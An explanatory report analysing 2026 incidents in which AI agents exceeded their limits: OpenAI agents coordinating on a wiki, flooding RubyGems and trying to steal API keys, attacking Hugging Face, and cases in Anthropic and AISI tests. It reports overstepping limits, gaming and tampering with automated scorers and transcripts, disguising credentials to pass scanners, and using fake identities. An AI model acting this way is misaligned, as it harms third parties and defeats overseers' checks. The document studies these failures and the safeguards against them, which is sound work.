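In May, agents doing timed web research discovered that they could post on DSEWiki, an obscure programming wiki. OpenAI had intended them to read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The agents turned the wiki into a message board, where they reportedly shared tips on cheating at their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, and researchers counted about 17,000 suspected agent edits across DSEWiki and other sites.

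A moderator began deleting the messages in June, and the agents responded by creating backup pages, SiliconANGLE reported. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew about the episode but kept quiet for weeks. The company later said it had filed the behaviour under research rather than security, according to SiliconANGLE.

People disagree about whether this was hacking. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself, which one AI expert told Reuters amounted to a hacking attempt. The Express Tribune (2026) said the agents' behaviour on third-party sites was not hacking and was in some respects closer to spam. Both descriptions can be right, because posting unwanted messages on an open wiki is a nuisance, while interfering with how the site works is closer to an attack.

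Fortune (2026) reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, such as posting messages and sharing data, on 12 sites besides the wiki. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told The Express Tribune that he had identified 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July. The two lists may overlap.

From 11 May, agents created RubyGems accounts every two to three minutes and uploaded packages in bulk, Engadget reported. When someone publishes a package there, a service called RubyDoc automatically builds documentation for it. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes how the agents exploited this to run instructions on RubyDoc's servers and make them download pages from UK government websites. The pages were already public and included information about council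 meetings. According to Engadget, the agents were using RubyDoc as a makeshift web browser because they lacked full internet access.

RubyGems removed more than 500 packages, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*. TechRadar reports more than 2,000 uploads over two days.

On 12 May the agents also tried to steal other users' API keys, which would have let them publish packages in those users' names. They tried to do this through a flaw that nobody reported until July. The RubyGems team told the researchers that the method could have worked under certain conditions, but found no evidence that anyone had used it successfully.

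The researchers identified the agents mainly from the packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or their author's name, and the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity to the wiki agents' methods the most convincing evidence. But RubyGems said its own data could not prove that AI agents had written the packages.

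OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". Its statement did not mention the API keys. OpenAI's involvement is therefore well established, but the claim that its agents attempted theft depends on the researchers' analysis of the packages.

### Mistakes, knowing violations and unforeseen uses

These cases fall into three kinds. Some models attacked a real target that they mistook for part of the test. Others knowingly exceeded the limits they had been given. In the remaining cases, agents used an openly available service in a way nobody had foreseen. Sorting the cases depends on what a model "believed" or "knew", and the only evidence for that is what it wrote in its reasoning, how it answered questions afterwards, and whether its behaviour changed when researchers changed the information it was given.

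The evidence that a model acted by mistake is strongest for Opus 4.7, though its mistake was about whether it had permission. Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers, the model answered that the company was real, and in 75% that the model had authorisation. Its reasoning treated the company as part of the exercise because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

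Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%. In the remaining cases, it mostly just read pages. This supports the view that the model would have behaved better if the limits had been clear. It should still have checked, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

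The limited evidence so far suggests that the early version of Opus 4.6 also mistook outside machines for part of the exercise. Its reasoning described them that way 87% of the time and almost never mentioned that they might belong to someone else. OpenAI says its own model made the same mistake in Irregular's test, but the company has published much less evidence.

The internal-only model is a more doubtful case. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to a fresh copy of the model, the copy judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. The model seems to have made a real mistake, though the mistake favored the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

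The clearest knowing violation is still the Hugging Face intrusion, in which some agents wrote that they had no permission and carried on.

Mythos 5's upload to PyPI is much harder to classify. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrote that it was probably in a simulation. In July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements.

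Some of Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the model's stated belief had little to do with its behaviour. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the outputs from the run to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way at the time. In replays of the run, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real when the model was about to commit to the upload. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

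Another experiment suggests that the model's behavior did depend on whether its target was real. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It may have had good reason to suspect that its target was real but kept going as long as any doubt remained.

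AISI's main case is unsettled for similar reasons. One would expect fake identities and old posts edited to look innocent both from an agent hiding something from real people and from a model playing the attacker in an elaborate exercise. The technical paper that Willison quotes leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, making the task appear impossible within its limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

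The wiki and RubyGems episodes both began as unforeseen uses of an open service. The wiki accepted posts, and RubyDoc routinely ran code from packages. But agents that exchange tips on getting around restrictions know the restrictions exist, so at least some of the wiki activity looks like a knowing violation.

An agent on RubyGems described its program in a code comment as a "malicious crawler". This suggests the agent recognised that its conduct was illegitimate, though the comment doesn't show what limits OpenAI had given it. The attempt to steal keys went well beyond unforeseen use of the service, whatever the agents understood about their instructions.

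### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but people had chosen the targets and wanted the information Claude could steal.

In the 2026 cases, the people who set the tasks wanted a test result or a completed spreadsheet, not a security company's database or a stranger's email address. The decision to target a real organisation first appeared in the model's own output.

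A developer can stop some attacks by finding customers with hostile aims and cutting them off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and other operations of this kind that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This approach would not have prevented the break-ins during tests, because the operator was the developer itself or a tester working with it. Those cases call for better isolation, clearer limits and someone watching the agents while they work.

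The group behind the espionage campaign used a Claude product that was available to customers, and got past its safeguards by presenting the attacks as legitimate security work. The hacking tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI could not measure whether such safeguards would prevent misuse, because the testers had switched off at least some of them.

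## Why did the agents do it, and would released models do the same?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who built it or gave it its task. OpenAI calls the scenario an outlier because it combined impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models further from the assignment. But OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training, which had rewarded smaller versions of it.

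### Impossible tasks and long runs

In OpenAI's internal tests, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The unsolved tasks were therefore over-represented on the board by a factor of about 4.2 (93 divided by 22), and each one was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other tasks. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, 93 would have come from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700, which is 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the rest. The ratio is the same however many tasks they actually discussed.

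An association this strong is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how an impossible task led an agent to the board. The obvious explanation is that agents looked for another way to pass once the intended way had failed. They may also just have had more time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task may still be running hours later, with many more chances to find the board. If the extra time was the cause, limiting how long agents run would help more than removing the impossible tasks. Comparing agents that had worked equally long on solved and unsolved tasks would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI's report contains no such comparison.

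The data on reasoning effort are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets and found that the chance of joining the board could rise with the budget. This is better evidence of a cause than the 93% figure because OpenAI, rather than the agents, set the budgets. Still, a larger budget gives an agent more time both to explore and to persist with its task.

An impossible task was not enough on its own to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Nearly three quarters of the agents with an unsolved task would then have ignored the board or never found it.

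According to Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that went unsolved. If the estimate is right, models must have found correct flags for some of those tasks by another route. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted these flags because it did not check how an agent had got them.

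### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched its models' reasoning in past training runs for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, and pasted the original into its answer. The answer matched, so the agent earned a reward, and training strengthened the steps that had led to it.

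In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date, but the site had no feature for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time, which also earned it a reward.

OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the internal-only model. Cheating also rose over the runs that contributed to the incident, though the vast majority was mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

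The agents' habit of contacting each other seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool learned to leave notes for one another on shared systems, and training reinforced this too. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

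The internal-only model may also have had practice with this package server. Its training overlapped with the period when agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet through the server. When its agents built a new board in July, they may have been repeating something the model learned in training.

This is good evidence that training contributed, since the behaviour earned rewards, became more common during training and then appeared in the tests. But models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. Repeating the training without the faulty rewards, to see whether the probing declined, would test this directly. The outside investigators could not check this part of OpenAI's account because their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

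Training this tendency out of agents is harder than repairing a faulty scoring program, because people often want an agent to find a shortcut. A programmer who asks for a bug fix may be pleased if the agent finds that someone has already written one. OpenAI says this makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The outside investigators concluded that the agents had a different main motive, partly because they already had a way to produce the answers.

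Wijk and colleagues found that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task. The agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right flag without hacking anything. But they hesitated to rely on this cheat because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that scoring would also include a check of their transcripts, which would fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

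Instead, they worked hard to make those flags look legitimate. They built easier versions of the target programs, hoping to swap them for the real ones, and developed ways to fake entries in their own transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to detect the flag in its transcript. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which agents thought might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. They hoped those records would reveal how the scorer worked.

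The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and label the reasons each one gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
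| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average. When Sol chose one main reason for each agent, it classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. They also note that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might read another agent's records for either purpose. Still, OpenAI's explanation seems to describe the less common motive.

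Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but they call for different precautions. Hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents that could already calculate the answers. Those agents focused mainly on the scorer, which every reinforcement learning task has in some form.

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. Several risked or ended their runs to get information for the others, for example by submitting early so that a hidden script could report on the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that had to decide whether to accept "permadeath". Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance to pass, so they had little to lose. OpenAI believes that the habit of asking other agents for help spread from training with the official collaboration tool, where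 cooperation is beneficial. The same training may explain the sacrifices, but nobody has tested that.

The agents also treated each other's behaviour as a justification. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Did they try to deceive people?

The agents made many attempts to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI found that they had tried to erase or alter their outputs and had planted malicious code where the evaluation software would run it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were about 50%. Whenever the agents explained their purpose, they said it was to fool the scorer.

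They also often reasoned about getting past automated security. For instance, when a scanner at Hugging Face rejected a file because it contained a stolen credential, an agent planned to disguise the credential.

Both investigations found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under the harmless-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics". Another agent considered keeping a method off the message board, apparently because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw. The agents also made no apparent effort to hide their chain of thought, in which they wrote openly that they were cheating.

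This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching and its descriptions were sometimes too charitable. It described the disguised code change without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, and its review suggested that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

The agents also had little reason to deceive anyone at OpenAI, because no person was supervising their work step by step. They thought they had to get past an automated scorer to pass, so they concentrated on the scorer. We can't tell from their behaviour what they would have done if a human reviewer had been in the way. In AISI's test, where a human maintainer was in the way, a Mythos 5 agent used fake identities against that person.

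OpenAI's agents showed more restraint in at least one case. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The first agent accepted the veto. But such ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and the agents that raised them often continued with other parts of the attack.

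The investigators found no agent that tried to report the attack to a human, and only between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. A few instead raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board.

### Rogue agents or poor containment?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the case a "rogue AI incident". Some security specialists instead see such cases mainly as containment failures. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since they had internet access and no hacking filters. A security practitioner quoted by IT Brief UK drew lessons from the same test, including blocking internet access by default and monitoring agents in real time.

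According to OpenAI, AISI thinks unclear instructions may also have contributed to the incident. AISI's prompt identified the practice networks and named several systems as out of bounds, but it did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

Antonino Vaccaro argues that "autonomous" is the wrong word for models because they form no intentions and follow the objectives people set. His objection applies even more strongly to "rogue", which suggests rebellion. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had given them.

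Weak containment let the agents get out, and switching off a filter removed an obstacle, but neither explains why they tried. Their instructions in ExploitGym were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that they would fail if they used another method. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Training had also strengthened the underlying behaviour, which OpenAI itself calls misaligned.

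The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for research files when they began to probe the package server in May.

The tendency to cheat was already well known. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributed reward hacking in its tests to misalignment, because the models cheated despite being aware that users did not want them to. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI's word "outlier" therefore describes the scale of the attack much better than it describes the behaviour that led to it.

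The two sides of the argument over "rogue" agree more than they appear to. The practitioner in IT Brief UK advised security teams to "assume any capable agent will try to bend its limits", a recommendation for better containment based on the view that the models will misbehave. "Misaligned" describes the Hugging Face agents more accurately than "rogue". "Rogue" is fair if it only means that they acted without permission, but it can wrongly suggest that they had abandoned their task for goals of their own.

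### How good are the models at hacking?

A model willing to attack but bad at it would be a much smaller problem. AISI measures ability with practice networks, called cyber ranges, and with shorter tasks that each test a single skill. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to do so, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

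Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Two successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Small differences in reliability also have a large effect on success over so many steps. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at about 95% of steps would finish 20% of its attempts, while one that succeeded at 98% would finish about 52%. In a real attack, an agent can go back and try again, but the calculation helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can lead it to succeed regularly rather than occasionally.

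The gap between models was smaller on the shorter tasks. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

These ranges are easier than many real networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's tests, notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so AISI could not conclude that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. However, the model kept improving as AISI raised its token budget to 100 million, so a test with a small budget can underestimate what a model can do.

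Newer models have done better but still fail at many difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard levels of the FrontierCyber benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". But Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software, that Sol had not identified.

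OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a capability threshold in the company's safety policy. In OpenAI's tests, the model took control of a computer through a web browser and combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said it had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised action. The Critical rating measures capability, so it does not indicate how likely Astra is to take such action.

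### How often do they attack without being asked?

AISI has tried to measure this in simulation, and reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters.

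Astra completed attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol, but this doesn't show that it was 4.6 times as inclined to attack, because completing an attack also takes skill. If both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, the results would have been almost exactly what AISI found. The difference in inclination could therefore be anywhere from zero to very large. The practical danger still increased, because a completed attack does harm whether it resulted from greater willingness or greater skill.

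OpenAI presents Astra as better behaved than Sol. The company says Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

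The security company Socket objected that OpenAI's launch announcement left out contrary findings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside tests that OpenAI described in Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model. In those tests, Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval. Continuing after such a request is more informative about the model's behaviour than a completion rate, because the request shows that Astra had identified a need for permission.

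Both sets of results can be right. Codex tasks are mostly ordinary programming work, while AISI's simulation involved hacking with the filters off. A model can behave better in everyday work and still be more dangerous in an unusual situation, and an average over 54,000 tasks could easily hide that.

It is also hard to know how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour. OpenAI warns that its alignment results are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or it might attack more freely because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's upload to PyPI pointed to the second possibility. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do to real targets.

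### Would product safeguards have stopped them?

GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but nobody can calculate how likely a Sol agent was to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many it launched. Customers also do not get the version that OpenAI and AISI tested. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, neither Sol nor Mythos 5 was commercially available in the configuration that AISI used.

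OpenAI's tests lacked the hacking filters and cautious system prompts that its products have. They also lacked Codex's optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the harness carries them out.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that replacing the simpler prompts it uses for research models with a production harness and system prompt could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's report attributes this result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear whether both had the same effect.

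A reduction that large would matter a great deal, but OpenAI published only the ratio, not the rates themselves. If, for example, 1 in 10 agents had compromised outside systems with the research prompt, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would with the production prompt. Among 50,000 agents, that could still be almost 50. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" drop by this much, and no outside group has reported repeating the experiment.

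The effect on a group of agents is even harder to predict. The attack on Hugging Face depended on a few discoveries that hundreds of agents copied, and a single agent made two of the most important ones. If only a hundredth as many agents had been willing to break the rules, too few might have gathered on the message board to start an attack, or one of them might have made the same discoveries a little later.

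The result suggests that the behaviour depends strongly on what a model has been told. Anthropic found a similar but smaller effect when it added a notice about permission to its replays of Opus 4.7's break-in. This is encouraging for companies that write careful instructions, but it also means the tendency is still in the model and may return when instructions are missing or badly written. Customers who build agents on a developer's model usually write their own system prompt, so OpenAI's hundredfold figure may not apply to them.

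The other protections also have gaps. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe, as one would expect when the assignment was to hack something. A filter on incoming requests would have had much less evidence of danger in May, when the assignment was a spreadsheet. Auto-review is better suited to that situation because it examines what an agent is about to do. OpenAI tried it on a set of runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But OpenAI already knew those actions were dangerous, and the experiment did not show how agents would behave if they knew about the reviewer and tried to get past it, as they had with the scorer.

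All these protections depend on a company running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters, a cautious system prompt or a reviewer. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI compared only capability, so its result doesn't show whether these models would attack anyone without being asked. If the gap stays this size, open-weight models with roughly Sol's hacking ability will be available within months of Sol's release, without OpenAI's safeguards.

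## What do the laboratories say their models contribute to building new ones?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much their models contribute to AI research. Some figures count output, such as lines of code, while others record how often an agent completes a task or how much of a task it handles. None measures how fast the resulting models improve. In several cases the company used AI both to do the work and to rate it.

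### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic reports that, in May 2026, it could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code its staff merged, meaning added to the shared code that the company runs. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

The count leaves out scripts and experimental code, which researchers write a lot of. Anthropic's leaders have included them in public estimates of 90% or more. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

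Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would not measure the rate of progress. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week and has enough chips for only two experiments. If an agent takes over 800 of the lines, its share rises from 0 to 80%, but the team still runs two experiments a week. A second team keeps writing 1,000 lines by hand while an agent adds 4,000 lines for charts and internal tools. The agent's share is again 80% and the team produces five times as much code, but its models may not improve any faster. In a third team, an agent finds a one-line change that halves the cost of training. This could be worth more than everything the other two agents wrote, yet it barely affects the agent's share of the code.

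Anthropic may partly resemble the second team. It says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output (0.2 × 8). If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times that output. These figures are rough, since some of the remaining lines are Claude's or came from other software, but they suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

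Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save the company four years.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

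### How much faster do researchers work?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude most of the extra work that inflates the count of lines of code.

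Respondents to the March poll had to estimate how much they would have produced without a tool they used every day. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic had used an earlier survey of its staff in a risk report that February. METR (2026) thought that survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. It is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from either survey.

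Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds at what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without corrections. The judge can tell whether the user complained, but presumably not whether a bug appeared weeks later. Anthropic says monthly changes in the mix of tasks can also cause short-term swings in the rate.

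### From 3x to 52x on one task

One of Anthropic's tests depends much less on opinion. Every time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

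The comparison between the two models is strong evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work, because the task stayed the same and the result was timed. But Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

Making a program 52 times as fast means removing about 98% of its running time, which is possible only if at least that much was avoidable. A company that spends huge sums on training has good reason to have removed most of the waste from its code already. If a fifth of the code's running time were still avoidable, no model could make it more than 1.25 times as fast, even one that scored 520x on Anthropic's test.

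### Can Claude choose what to do next?

The coding figures and the speed test both measure work that people chose. Anthropic has published two results on whether Claude can take over some of those choices.

The first is a research project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. If the gap had been between 60% and 80% accuracy, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

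The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents worked for 800 hours, around ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and the computing cost about $18,000. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, possibly because it suited the test setup rather than solving the problem in general. That is a risk whenever an agent works to raise a fixed score.

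For the second result, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

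Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, Claude would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they chose badly in over two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because it compares models on the same moments.

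### What does it mean that Claude "leads" 26% of the work?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers a much wider range of work. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported how much of Anthropic's AI research had reached the upper levels in August 2026.

| Level | What it means | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | AI adds nothing, helps occasionally, or assists a person who does most of the driving | Under 10% |
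| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction | Between 64% and 74% |
| 4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level request | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, so the share at level 3 can be inferred from the other figures. In most of the company's research, therefore, a person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces.

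Under Epoch AI's definition, a person still oversees the work that an AI "leads". At level 4, for example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Claude would read the logs, test several explanations and write a fix. The researcher would tell it to drop one unpromising idea, then check the fix and approve it. At level 5, according to Mint, the system would have to notice the problem itself, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

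The level-4 share was under 1% in February, so it grew at least 26-fold in six months. Claude's abilities may have improved much less. If 26 out of 100 tasks moved from level 3 to level 4 and the rest did not change, the average level would rise by only 0.26 points. Many tasks may have been just short of level 4 in February, so a modest improvement would have been enough to move them all up.

The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, so it could easily miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation. The company's own models then rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. A model could give Claude too much credit, for example by overlooking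 a short human message that redirected a long project. Having people rate a sample of the same records would show how large this problem is.

Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Independent checks are especially valuable because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as ETV Bharat reported.

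Human supervision at level 4 can also be limited. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the harness carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked at least 21,000 that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of them reach a person. The researcher who approves an agent's finished work has therefore probably not seen most of the steps behind it.

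### OpenAI's "research intern"

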